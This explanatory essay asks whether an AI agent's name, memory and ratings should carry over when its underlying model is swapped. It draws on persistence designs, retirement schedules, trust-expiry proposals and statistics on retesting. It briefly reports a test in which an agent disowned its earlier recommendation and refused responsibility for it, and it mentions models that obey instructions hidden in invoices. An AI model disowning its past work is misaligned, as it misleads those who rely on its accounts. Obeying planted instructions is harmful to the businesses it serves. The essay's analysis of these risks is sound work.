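# Whether an AI agent's identity and reputation should survive a change of its underlying model

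## What changes and what stays when an agent's model is replaced

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks with tools that let it read files, send messages, fill in forms and run code. The people and firms that deploy agents, called operators, mostly rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Providers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, so an agent in service for a year will probably run on several. Its name, stored memory and customer ratings usually carry over with each change. People who design and study these systems disagree about whether the trust an agent earned under its old model should carry over too.

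Suppose a bookkeeping agent reconciles bank statements and prepares sales-tax returns for small shops, and its operator replaces the model overnight. The agent keeps its name, its entry in an online marketplace, and its good ratings from a thousand completed jobs. It also keeps its login credentials, its links to the accounting software, its notes on each shop's odd habits, and its standing rules, such as "never file a return without the owner's approval". The shop owners see no change, but a different model now reads the statements, classifies a payment to a builder as a repair or an investment, and determines when to stop for human input.

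Such a model swap can take the operator very little work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one line in a settings file sets the model, and OpenAI's *Codex Models* describes a command that changes it during a conversation.

### The parts of an agent

An agent works in a loop. Ordinary code, which developers call the harness, gathers the operator's instructions, the relevant notes from memory, the task and the results of the previous step, and sends them to the model as one long text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the March statement. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text again, until the job ends.

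Tools and permissions limit what the agent can do. Without a payment tool, it cannot pay anyone, whatever model it runs on. The harness sets how much text the model receives, how often it may retry and which steps need a human's approval. Instructions supply goals and limits, and memory supplies facts about this customer that no model could know from its training, but both have an effect only through the model that reads them. If *x* is everything the harness sends and *p*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model responds with action *a*, then a swap replaces *p* but leaves *x* unchanged, at least at the first step of a job. Hard limits in the code therefore still hold after a swap, while written rules hold only as well as the new model follows them.

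Zhao and Zhao (2026) formalise this split in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, which a site for Codex developers summarises. They write an agent as 𝒜 = 𝒫 ▷ (ℰ, 𝒮). The lasting part 𝒫 holds the agent's installed identity (name, relationships, values, history), its private memory, and a "body" of code, tools and policies. The replaceable part ℰ holds the model, the harness and the host machine, and 𝒮 holds the channels through which people reach the agent, such as a chat window. The sign ▷ means that the lasting part runs on the rest without owning it. Treating the model as replaceable equipment is contestable, because the model decides how to book a doubtful invoice, and this definition excludes it from what makes the agent itself.

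The parts of an agent can also belong to different companies. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a service, in public beta since September 2026, in which OpenAI supplies the harness and manages the agent's sessions. The developer connects the tools and may supply the machine on which the agent runs. The agent can therefore start working differently even if the developer changes nothing.

Users have noticed how much the model contributes to an agent's behaviour. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, one user complained that the retired coding models followed written specifications exactly, while their successors added things and took short cuts. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* reports a similar protest over a later retirement, in which users argued that transferring their documents and settings did not bring back the old model's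 manner. These complaints come from people who liked the old models, so controlled experiments are a better measure of how much behaviour changes.

### Kinds of swap

The kind of swap matters because it determines who made the decision, who knew beforehand, and whether anyone could test the new model first.

An operator who chooses to upgrade picks a better model and can test it on old jobs before any customer uses it. But many operators never choose. If the settings file doesn't name a model, Codex uses whichever one OpenAI currently recommends. According to the developer site that summarises Zhao and Zhao, every installation that took a routine software update on 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, changed model without the user's awareness. That is a fair point about users who hadn't named a model in the settings, but those who had would have kept theirs.

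Other swaps save money. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, it described the model as nearly matching Astra on complex work at a lower cost, and suggested it for repeated and long-running jobs. Bookkeeping fits that description well. But the operator keeps the saving, while the shop owner bears the result if Sol handles sales tax worse than Astra.

A provider forces a replacement when it withdraws the model. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI recommended starting with GPT-5.5 for most Codex tasks. By mid-September it had announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию* (2026), reported that OpenAI advised Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol and to check every custom agent, scheduled task and script that names the old model. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire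 GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI also pointed Codex users to GPT-6 Astra.

The retirement went ahead as scheduled on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that republishes the company's announcements. Access through the API, the pay-per-use interface by which programs call a model directly, did not change. At the start of December, GPT-5.5 still had no API shutdown date, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). An operator who reached the model through a subscription therefore had to switch, while one running an identical agent through the API did not.

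The replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, is itself due to leave Codex on 23 December 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI withdrew the model it replaced. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes the company's general practice of retiring models "two generations back". OpenAI gave Codex subscribers using the older GPT-5.4 one month's notice, from 31 July to 31 August, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra, which is due to leave Codex on the same day as Sol. API customers get more notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster removal.

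These intervals affect how much reputation an agent can build. An agent that finishes twenty jobs a week needs fifty weeks to complete a thousand. If each new model reset its record to zero, an agent on the subscription schedule might never build much of one.

An agent's model can change without any action by the operator. Providers sell a model both as a snapshot, which is a fixed version with a date in its name, and under an alias, which is a shorter name that they can point to a newer version. For instance, a user's list in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* pairs the snapshot gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 with the alias gpt-5.1. If the operator writes the alias into the settings file, the provider decides when the model next changes.

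A specific version number does not always prevent this. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). On Google's separate cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. OpenAI's API also returns errors. An error stops the agent, but the operator finds out that the model is gone. Providers also change models without renaming them, as OpenAI did in May 2026 when it changed the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

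Automatic routing changes the model from one request to the next. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and left the smaller model off the model menu. An agent with a similar arrangement could run on two models in one afternoon. Its ratings would then cover the work of both, even before anyone deliberately replaced its model.

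Any of these swaps is a silent change if nobody tells the people who rely on the agent. Whether they could detect it themselves is a separate technical question.

### What a reputation does

An agent's record is the stored history of its outcomes, ratings and incidents. Its reputation is the public summary of that record, attached to the name or key by which others recognise it. Trust is one party's willingness to rely on the agent for a given task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, lists reputation and trust as separate elements of its framework. Two shop owners can read the same ratings, and one may trust the agent with her tax return while the other trusts it only with his receipts.

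Trust should match what the agent can really do, which Tomašev and colleagues call calibration. They also observe that handing work to an agent one has come to trust differs in expected cost and confidence from handing it to a stranger. After an undisclosed swap, the shop owner believes she is giving work to an agent she trusts, but she may be giving it to a stranger. This hardly matters when she can easily check the work, but it does matter when the work is hard to check or impossible to undo.

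Reputation has two uses here, one of which is prediction. Suppose the bookkeeping agent made no serious error in its thousand jobs. If the jobs were alike and independent, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) puts its true rate of serious error below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That figure describes the old model working with this agent's instructions, memory and tools. For the new model it is a guess, and its accuracy depends on how similarly the two models behave on this kind of work. The first few jobs may not reveal a bad guess. If the new model makes a serious error in one job out of fifty, it still has about an 82% chance of completing its first ten jobs without one.

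Reputation also encourages care, because a bad rating can lose someone future business. This works only if that person can foresee the loss and act differently. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change when a customer leaves one star, but the operator can respond by testing more, paying refunds or going back to the old model. Suppose a cheaper, worse model saves the operator $3,600 a year, but would lose it $20,000 of business if customers noticed the decline. Switching then loses money on average only if the chance of their noticing is above 18%. The threat of a bad reputation therefore weakens as swaps become harder to notice, even though the operator would lose just as much if customers did notice.

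Prediction depends on stable behaviour, and discipline depends on there being somebody whom a loss can deter. Replacing the model may change the agent's behaviour, but it can leave that somebody in place.

### Three questions that come apart

Much of the argument about replacing an agent's model conflates three questions: whether it is still the same agent, whether its record still predicts its behavior, and who is responsible for what it does.

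A surgeon who returns to work after a stroke is the same person, with the same licence and the same obligations to former patients. But her two thousand past operations are now a poorer guide to how the next one will go. A sensible hospital would test her before letting her operate, and it could do so without thinking she had become someone else.

Copying an agent has the opposite effect. If a second firm runs an exact copy of the bookkeeping agent, model included, under a different name, there are then two agents, with different customers and increasingly different memories. Zhao and Zhao likewise hold that agents can share the same code and remain distinct. Yet a customer of the copy can learn nearly as much from the thousand old jobs as a customer of the original can, and the second firm answers for the copy's mistakes. If the first operator instead sells the agent outright with its model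 unchanged, the work may go on exactly as before, but customers don't know the party that now has something to lose.

An operator who insists that an agent is still the same after its model is replaced has not shown that anyone should trust it to prepare a tax return. Replacing the model also doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility for errors the agent made before the change.

Philosophers know the question of sameness as the ship of Theseus. In Plutarch's telling, the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing each rotten plank with a sound one, until people disputed whether it was still the same ship. Settling that dispute would not have shown whether the new planks leaked, just as deciding whether an agent is the same after its model is replaced does not show whether the new model works well.

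There are five main positions on what should happen to the trust an agent has earned. The first is that the agent is its name, memory and instructions, which outlast the model, so it should keep its whole record. The second is that the record belongs to the model that did the work, so the agent should be treated as a newcomer after each swap until it has proved itself again. The third is a compromise in which old outcomes count for less, depending on how much changed and what fresh tests show. The fourth is that the reputation should attach to the operator, who chose both models and can pay for the damage. The fifth is that an AI agent cannot hold a reputation at all, because its behaviour is too easy to replace for a record to predict it and no penalty can deter it.

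## The view that the agent stays the same and keeps its record

On this view, the bookkeeping agent is the same agent after its operator replaces the model, so it keeps its thousand good ratings. Its notes on each shop, its standing rules and its half-finished returns carry over. A shop owner who finds a mistake in last quarter's return also needs to be able to trace the agent that prepared it.

On this view, an agent also keeps its bad ratings when its model changes. If a new model made a new agent, an operator could escape a poor record by changing one line in a settings file. Anyone who thinks a model change should erase a good reputation has to explain why it shouldn't also erase a bad one.

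### What lasts and what the operator can replace

The most developed version of the view is *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, in which Zhao and Zhao separate two questions. What produces the agent's behaviour right now? The model and the harness do. What must continue for the work of March and the work of June to come from one agent? Their answer is the lasting part 𝒫, which they write as:

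𝒫 = (*I*, *M*, *B*)

The letters stand for identity, memory and body. The bookkeeping agent's name belongs to *I*, its notes on the shops and its unfinished returns to *M*, and the rule against filing without approval to *B*.

If *v* stands for a recorded version and a prime marks the state after the swap, a pure model swap must satisfy three conditions:

*v*(*I*′) = *v*(*I*), *v*(*M*) ≼ *v*(*M*′), *v*(*B*′) = *v*(*B*)

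The sign ≼ means that the new memory can be shown to continue the old one. Memory may gain a note about a new shop, but it can't be quietly reset. The operator may still revise the code or the identity in a separate, authorised change.

Anyone who copies the folder to a second server has the same files and the same identifier, so Zhao and Zhao also require a traceable history and a single holder of authority. Each transfer raises a counter, and the software rejects work from any process that still has the old number. They express these requirements as six invariants, conditions that every valid move must satisfy, and they state what their experiments did not cover.

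| Invariant | What it requires during a swap | What the live studies left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | The installed identity stays the same and has a traceable history | An authorised change of identity |
| Memory | Memory and unfinished work carry over without a silent reset | A crash while the software converts stored files |
| Body | The code version stays the same unless the operator declares a change | A swap combined with a change of code |
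| Authority | Only one running copy may act as the agent | A rogue copy with working credentials |
| Capability | The software reports any missing tool or permission | A move to a set-up that lacks a needed tool |
| Self-description | The names of the model, machine or chat account don't replace the agent's own | A session with conflicting names |

None of the six obliges the operator to tell customers that the model has changed.

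Agents sometimes fail the condition on self-description, though it looks trivial. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that lost its persona but still remembered having been Paul. The follow-up experiments kept the same model and varied whether the harness sent the persona instructions on every turn or only at the start of a session. In some replies the agent still spoke as Paul, and in others it said "I'm Claude". An identity file can therefore remain on disk without controlling what the agent writes.

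### One agent through a model swap

Suppose the operator moves the bookkeeping agent from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code halfway through a shop's quarterly return. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a six-step procedure for such a move.

1. Quiesce. The software stops taking new jobs, finishes or cancels short ones, and raises the authority counter so that a leftover process can't file anything.
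2. Checkpoint. It saves the versions of the identity, code and memory, together with the half-finished return and the agent's place in its message queue.
3. Validate. It compares hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, and checks that the new set-up has the tools that the return needs.
4. Bind. It connects the agent to Claude Code and to the accounting software, with login details held on the target machine.
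5. Rehydrate. It loads the identity, memory and code into a fresh session. The old chat transcript doesn't count as memory, so the new model knows only what the agent had saved.
6. Resume. It runs health checks, claims the new authority number, finds out whether any unconfirmed filing really went through, and continues the return under its old task number.

This prevents expensive faults, such as two copies of the agent filing the same return. But no step has the new model redo last month's invoices so that someone can compare its answers with the old model's.

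### What the experiments found

Zhao and Zhao built the design into an open-source program, Enoch, and first tried it on an established agent with real memories. They moved the agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and 22 historical task IDs. Twelve replies after the change of model were logged under Claude's name.

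That log came from the client software on the user's side, and nobody independently confirmed which model had answered. The model and the harness also changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The agent had no unfinished job at the time. A separate test moved a half-done task from one machine to another, but it used the same model and harness for both halves.

In each of the repeated trials, a fresh agent moved from Codex to Muse, another AI service, and back. The agent was given three ledger entries, a multiplier and a marker to remember. Codex added up the entries, Muse multiplied the subtotal and stored a second marker, and Codex then had to recall both markers and the result. After a successful qualification run, all five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five controls that ran the same calculations without leaving Codex. In a further trial, the experimenters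 killed the Muse process before its first reply. The agent recovered, finished the task once, and rejected a reply that carried the old request's code.

These are good results for the software that moves the files, but they are weaker evidence of reliability, because a person relayed the messages to Muse, the Muse sessions shared one conversation, and an earlier pilot, excluded from the count, needed manual recovery. Five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Muse's underlying model is also unknown.

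This kind of test would detect an agent that had lost its memory, but not one that had become worse at bookkeeping, because almost any current model can add three numbers. Zhao and Zhao make the same distinction, claiming "mechanical continuity" for the deployments they tested but saying that their results do not establish equal behaviour.

### Others who separate the agent from its model

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, writes, "The model is ephemeral. The agent is not." Its *Context Constitution*, a list of values for such agents, says that an agent's identity should continue across model generations.

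Letta tested whether models accept this view. In one scenario, an AI model plays an administrator who has just moved the agent from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. The administrator asks whether the agent feels like a new entity and presses it for up to 20 turns to make a fresh start. Another model judges the replies. Continuity across models was among the principles that agents violated most often. Letta's own instructions considerably improved adherence to this principle, but agents that began with the approved answer often abandoned it under pressure. One eventually attributed an earlier recommendation to "a prior process" and refused to take responsibility for it.

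Letta's worry is reasonable, since an agent that disowns last month's advice may also ignore last month's promises. But an agent instructed to affirm its continuity would do so even if the new model were worse at sales tax, so the affirmation can't support the agent's rating.

Some hobbyists have reached the same view from experience. *I Changed the Model, but Rowan Stayed* is a Liverpool man's account of his home assistant, Rowan, whose memory, rules and permissions he keeps in files outside the model. After he installed a stronger model, Rowan still worked from the memories he had approved, and he still had to review every new one. Her voice changed, though, and at one point she made claims of inner presence that his rules forbid. He was also the only judge of whether Rowan had stayed, and he badly wanted her to.

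A forum post, *AI identity is not tied to its model*, goes further and argues that an agent's history shapes its values more than its weights do. It cites Pith, an agent on the social site Moltbook that had run on Claude 4.5 Opus. Pith compared its switch to another model, Kimi K2.5, to "waking up in a different body". A commenter thought this almost completely false, arguing that models adopt whatever role the context suggests because training has made them helpful, but stop when the role conflicts with values that training has fixed. The commenter cited a long conversation that led towards a plan for genocide, which Claude Opus refused to write. One user's trial is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, changing the model can change the limits on an agent's conduct even if every stored instruction stays the same.

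### The firm that keeps its name

In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, the software developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes working through five model configurations in three weeks and calls the model "a junior engineer on a revolving contract". This comparison leads to the most intuitive argument for keeping the record. An accountancy firm keeps its reputation while its staff come and go, and clients accept this because the files, the procedures and the partners' supervision remain. An agent's counterparts to these are its memory, its written rules and the steps that need a human's approval.

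Meiklejohn's project illustrates the comparison. After an automatic database routine helped corrupt his data, he added a rule against such routines to the instructions that every model reads. The rule has stayed in place through every configuration since. A new model can follow it without having been involved in the accident, much as a new employee can follow an office manual.

But the same instructions did not produce the same work. Meiklejohn required each code change to include a statement of its risks and a record of its tests. Codex 5.3 supplied both right away. On a similar task, Composer 2 left them out until an automatic check blocked the change, and its slowest attempt took 23 saved revisions, only one of which contained the feature. Meiklejohn says the project's continuity lies in the people and conventions around the agents, not in the agents, so he supports only part of the view.

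The comparison with a firm is also imperfect because a new model takes over all of an agent's work, while a new employee takes over only part of a firm's. Suppose twenty bookkeepers share a firm's work equally, and each makes a serious error in 0.1% of jobs. If the firm replaces one of them with a newcomer who makes serious errors in 2% of jobs, its overall rate rises to about 0.2%. If an agent's new model makes serious errors in 2% of jobs, the agent's rate rises to 2%. The firm's remaining staff can also train the newcomer and notice her mistakes, whereas an agent usually has no colleagues left from before the swap.

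A firm chooses its staff and pays for their mistakes. The bookkeeping agent's operator does both of these things, not the agent itself, so economic theories of why a business name keeps its value under new owners apply more to the operator than to the agent.

A closer comparison is an accountant who works alone and sells her practice, including its name, files and client list. Her clients have good reason to leave their files with the practice, but they would also want to know who will do their taxes.

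### Same name, different companion

Users of Replika, an AI companion app, went through a change of this sort in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role play without warning. The companions kept their names, but many users felt that somebody else had taken their place. Researchers who analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. In 40 of the 100 sad posts they read closely, the writer was grieving for the total loss of the companion.

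Because the company had removed a feature and forum posts over-represent the most upset users, the researchers also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. When the companion turned cold, with no way back to the old version, users rated their mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 when it behaved as before. Users rated the break in the companion's identity at 46 even when the update only improved its grasp of language, compared with 18 for no change. An operator who swaps in a better model can't assume that customers will see it as the same agent.

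A defender can answer that AI companions are a special case, because people pay mostly for their manner. A shop owner may not care if her bookkeeping agent becomes curt, but she will care if it starts recording repairs as investments. Keeping the agent's name and memory would reassure her no more than it reassured Replika's users.

### Where the agent's boundary lies

The second objection is that an AI system has no single obvious boundary, so "the same agent" can mean several things. Douglas and colleagues distinguish six possible boundaries, which *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) lists as weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the whole system in its setting. The bookkeeping agent ended with the swap if its boundary is the weights, but continued with a new part if its boundary is the whole system. Loi also reports Beckmann and Butlin's view that a change of model breaks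 the continuity of what they call a virtual instance, even if the user sees one unbroken conversation.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) reports that Douglas and colleagues found that changing an agent's boundary altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. They also found that an interviewer's expectations influenced how models described themselves, which is another reason to discount Pith's and Rowan's testimony. Loi cautions that a model's readiness to adopt a boundary doesn't make that boundary the true one, and this applies to every side. An operator may have good engineering reasons to define the agent as the whole system, but customers don't have to accept that definition when they decide whom to trust.

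### Why lineage is not enough

Defenders can answer both objections well by distinguishing lineage (where the agent came from and who authorised its continuation) from likeness (how it behaves). Loi notes that the same bearer can persist through a change of character, and that different bearers can have the same character. Zhao and Zhao similarly point out that an authorised successor may behave differently, while an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. Replika's companions could therefore have remained the same companions even though they changed for the worse.

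This defends the claim that the agent keeps its identity, but it weakens the case for letting it keep its reputation. If an agent's behaviour can change while its lineage stays the same, its lineage is poor evidence of how it will behave.

Loi describes a stricter definition of identity, proposed by Ferrario, under which an AI system remains the same only if it remains equally trustworthy in the same respects. Under that definition, the same agent would deserve the same trust. But the operator would have to show that the new model is as trustworthy as the old one before claiming that the agent is still the same, and comparing file hashes can't show that.

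The hashes show that the new model has the same notes and rules available, so it is unlikely to make a mistake because a note went missing. They don't show how often it will read the right note and still book the builder's invoice wrongly. To justify carrying the thousand ratings over at full value, the operator needs evidence that the two models handle such invoices about equally well, which only a comparison of their behaviour can provide.

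## The view that a new model must earn trust again

On this view, the bookkeeping agent's thousand good jobs are evidence about the old model working with the agent's notes and rules. Once the operator installs a different model, that evidence is out of date, and shop owners should treat the agent as a newcomer until it passes new tests.

The agent can still count as the same one, and it loses only the presumption that it will prepare the next tax return as well as it did the last.

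### Why a swap would expire the record

An agent's record predicts its future work only if whatever produced the record is still doing the work. The model largely determines what an agent does, so the record stops being predictive when the operator replaces the model. Bound's *Why Not Reputation?*, a documentation page for a software project, puts this most bluntly, saying that months of reputation become irrelevant "at the moment of a silent model update". The page also rejects reputation for agents altogether, but the argument about model changes doesn't depend on that conclusion.

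Researchers can measure how much an agent's performance depends on its model. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness, together with how well it suited particular models, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The choice of model and variation between runs accounted for the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models under three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a task was solved, the harness 0.3%, and the task 32%. The model's share depends on which models the researchers chose, since three equally good models would produce almost no difference.

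Some results suggest that the harness can affect performance more than the model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one harness and 34% under another, a wider gap than the one between models under either harness. This is a good reason for an agent's record to expire after a change of harness as well as a change of model. Changing the model is still risky, because the new one may work badly with the existing harness.

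Memory complicates the argument more, because a new model can inherit its predecessor's work history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports one test on a task where Qwen3.5-27B had outscored the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B by nearly 50 points. When the smaller model took over the larger one's work history, it scored about 35 points higher than when it had handled every session itself. A new bookkeeping model that can read how its predecessor treated the builder's invoices may likewise do better than one without that history. It is therefore too strong to call the old record irrelevant, but only a test can show how much of it still holds.

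### Hidden quality and the expiry rule

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) turns this view into a design. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets such as the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

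Agents have the same problem. Each has a true success rate, but a customer sees only what the operator advertises. If half the agents in a marketplace succeed 92% of the time and the other half 55%, a customer who can't tell them apart should expect 73.5% from any of them, so an operator who pays for a better model earns no more trust than one who doesn't. In a simulation Mittal ran with these two rates and no checks, nearly every operator stopped paying for reliability, and the average success rate fell to 55%. A model swap can create the same problem within a single agent, because its listing stays the same while its quality changes.

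The proposed remedy is a "trust layer", software that sits between the customer's system and the agent. Each listing would carry a capability descriptor instead of a bare claim such as "summarises contract clauses". In Mittal's example, the descriptor gives a success rate of about 0.91 and the name, size and date of the test used to measure it. It includes a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It also gives an expiry date thirty days away and the version, v3.2, of the backend (the model behind the agent).

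Customers can check the claim by setting a task whose answer they already know. An independent assessor can also run a public test and sign a transcript that others can reproduce. These results and the outcomes of real jobs make up the agent's reputation. If the backend version changes, the trust layer marks the earlier evidence as expired and requires new validation.

However, the software can apply this rule only if the operator enters the new version number. The expiry date limits the harm from a dishonest or forgetful operator. At twenty jobs a week, the bookkeeping agent could finish about 86 jobs in the thirty days after an undeclared swap. If the new model makes a serious error in one job out of fifty, one or two of those jobs will contain such an error before the old evidence expires.

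Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. Its simulation assumed the success rates and didn't query any language model, so it illustrates the mathematics but doesn't show that the rule would work in a real marketplace. There is also little research on the general problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, of which 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

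*Anumati* (2026) applies a similar rule to consent. When an agent records that it has understood another service's policy, the record includes a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings. If the fingerprint changes, the agent must evaluate the policy again, but it keeps its identity and history. A financial service can require this after any change, while a low-risk service can be less strict. A marketplace could let shop owners make the same choice about test results.

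### Trusted agents get less checking

Out-of-date trust can do more harm than no trust, because it reduces the checking that would reveal a problem. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect among language models in a survival game. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew one part. An agent could spend a coin to check a teammate's part. Submitting a wrong password killed the agent that submitted it, but if nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

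Chen compared each model's behaviour with and without memory of earlier games. When the teammate was always right, memory reduced Claude Opus 4.6's checks from 4.9 a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1's from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut their checks by more than half, while GPT-5.4 mini cut them slightly and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Flash scored worst in every version of the game, mostly because it checked so much and so rarely submitted a password. It is sensible to check a reliable partner less, as long as the partner stays reliable.

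In another version, the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus's checks rose from 1.3 a game to 2.5 and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9, but both models still checked far less than they did without any memory. The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent's part when that agent had failed in the first two games, but 24% when the two failures came four games apart. A new bookkeeping model that makes one serious error in fifty jobs would also produce widely spaced failures.

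Chen ran only five to ten series of games per condition, used simple arithmetic puzzles, and never swapped a model. Applying the results to swaps is therefore an inference, though a natural one, because a well-regarded agent is checked least, even just after a swap, when its behaviour is least certain. Mistakes also came to light faster in the game, where a wrong password killed somebody at once, than they might in a real business, where a shop owner may not hear about a wrong tax return for a year.

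### What it costs to earn trust back

Let θ be the new model's true success rate on some kind of job. Someone who knows nothing about θ might consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it as Beta(1, 1). *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, gives every new agent this prior.

Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After *n* successes and no failures, the distribution is Beta(*n* + 1, 1), whose density is (*n* + 1)θⁿ. The probability that the true rate is no higher than some threshold *t* is the area under this curve from 0 to *t*:

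P(θ ≤ *t*) = *t*ⁿ⁺¹

To be 95% confident that the rate exceeds *t*, this probability must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *t* − 1

A threshold of 0.95 gives 57.4, so the model needs 58 faultless tests. A threshold of 0.99 gives 297.1, so it needs 298.

| Success rate to exceed, with 95% confidence | Faultless tests needed | Time at twenty live jobs a week |
|---|---|---|
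| 95% | 58 | 3 weeks |
| 99% | 298 | 15 weeks |
| 99.7% | 997 | 50 weeks |

The old model's thousand clean jobs supported roughly the standard in the last row. An agent relying on live work would need longer than the ten weeks between the Codex retirements of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to reach even the 99% standard. Running the new model on stored jobs is much quicker and requires little beyond the model fees and someone's time to check the answers.

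Requiring a faultless run is also harsh. A model with a true success rate of 99% has only a 56% chance of passing all 58 tests. If it fails once, it needs 92 tests in total to support the same claim that its success rate exceeds 95%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, resemble the live work, and have the same chance of success. They also assume that the checker notices every error and that the model doesn't change again. Fifty-eight invoices from one builder count as far fewer than 58 independent tests, since a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. The calculation also treats a misspelt supplier's name and a false tax return as equal failures, so an operator should test for serious errors separately. The uniform prior treats the new model as completely unknown. An operator who expects more of it because of the agent's old record would need fewer tests,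 which is the idea behind giving that record partial weight.

### When a reset punishes improvement

Apple's App Store followed something close to this rule for almost ten years. Each time a developer updated an app, the store reset the app's displayed rating and showed "No Ratings" until five customers had rated the new version. In September 2017, Apple began letting developers keep their old rating. In *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, Leyden (2021) used the change as a natural experiment, with weekly data on apps from the year before and the year after.

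In *platform design can stifle innovation*, a summary of a study published later, Leyden reports that developers updated their apps about 35% more often once Apple stopped resetting ratings with each update. The resets had discouraged updates to highly rated apps most, and had reduced bug fixes as well as new features. Average ratings rose after Apple ended the resets.

An operator with a thousand good ratings would face the same temptation to put off switching to a better model. The delay could be dangerous if the old model has a security weakness, such as a tendency to obey instructions a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. Customers would also keep getting outdated work. Leyden also expected some developers of low-rated apps to update just to escape their ratings, but couldn't test this because Apple kept the reset as an option.

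The App Store is an imperfect guide to model swaps. Most app updates change only part of the product, so the ratings Apple discarded were still informative. Developers also could not recover a rating by passing a test and had to wait for customers to leave new ones. The study is therefore strong evidence against a reset when only new customer ratings can restore an agent's reputation, but weaker evidence when the operator can restore it by testing the new model.

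The wrong change can also trigger a reset. In *AI Agent Metadata on IPFS*, RNWY complains of a "v2 penalty" on a public registry of agents, where an agent that updates its description can look brand new and lose the benefit of its history. RNWY has an interest in this complaint because it offers a service that preserves such histories. But correcting a typo in a description doesn't change how the agent works, and a rule tied to the model version would leave the agent's reputation in place.

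### Making disclosure cheaper than concealment

The operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by testing the new model before customers depend on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests, covering important cases and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model version changes. The operator compares the results with the old model's, then accepts the update or reverts to the old model. For the bookkeeping agent, the set could contain 298 old invoices whose correct treatment an accountant has confirmed.

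*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of such tests on several Claude models. Database and login functions mostly worked, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing lists, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the instructions called for Python. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced change as the cause, though a single failure could be chance. Repeating each test helps distinguish the two. Average scores aren't enough, since they can hide declines on particular questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) found upgrades that raised the average but did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of questions.

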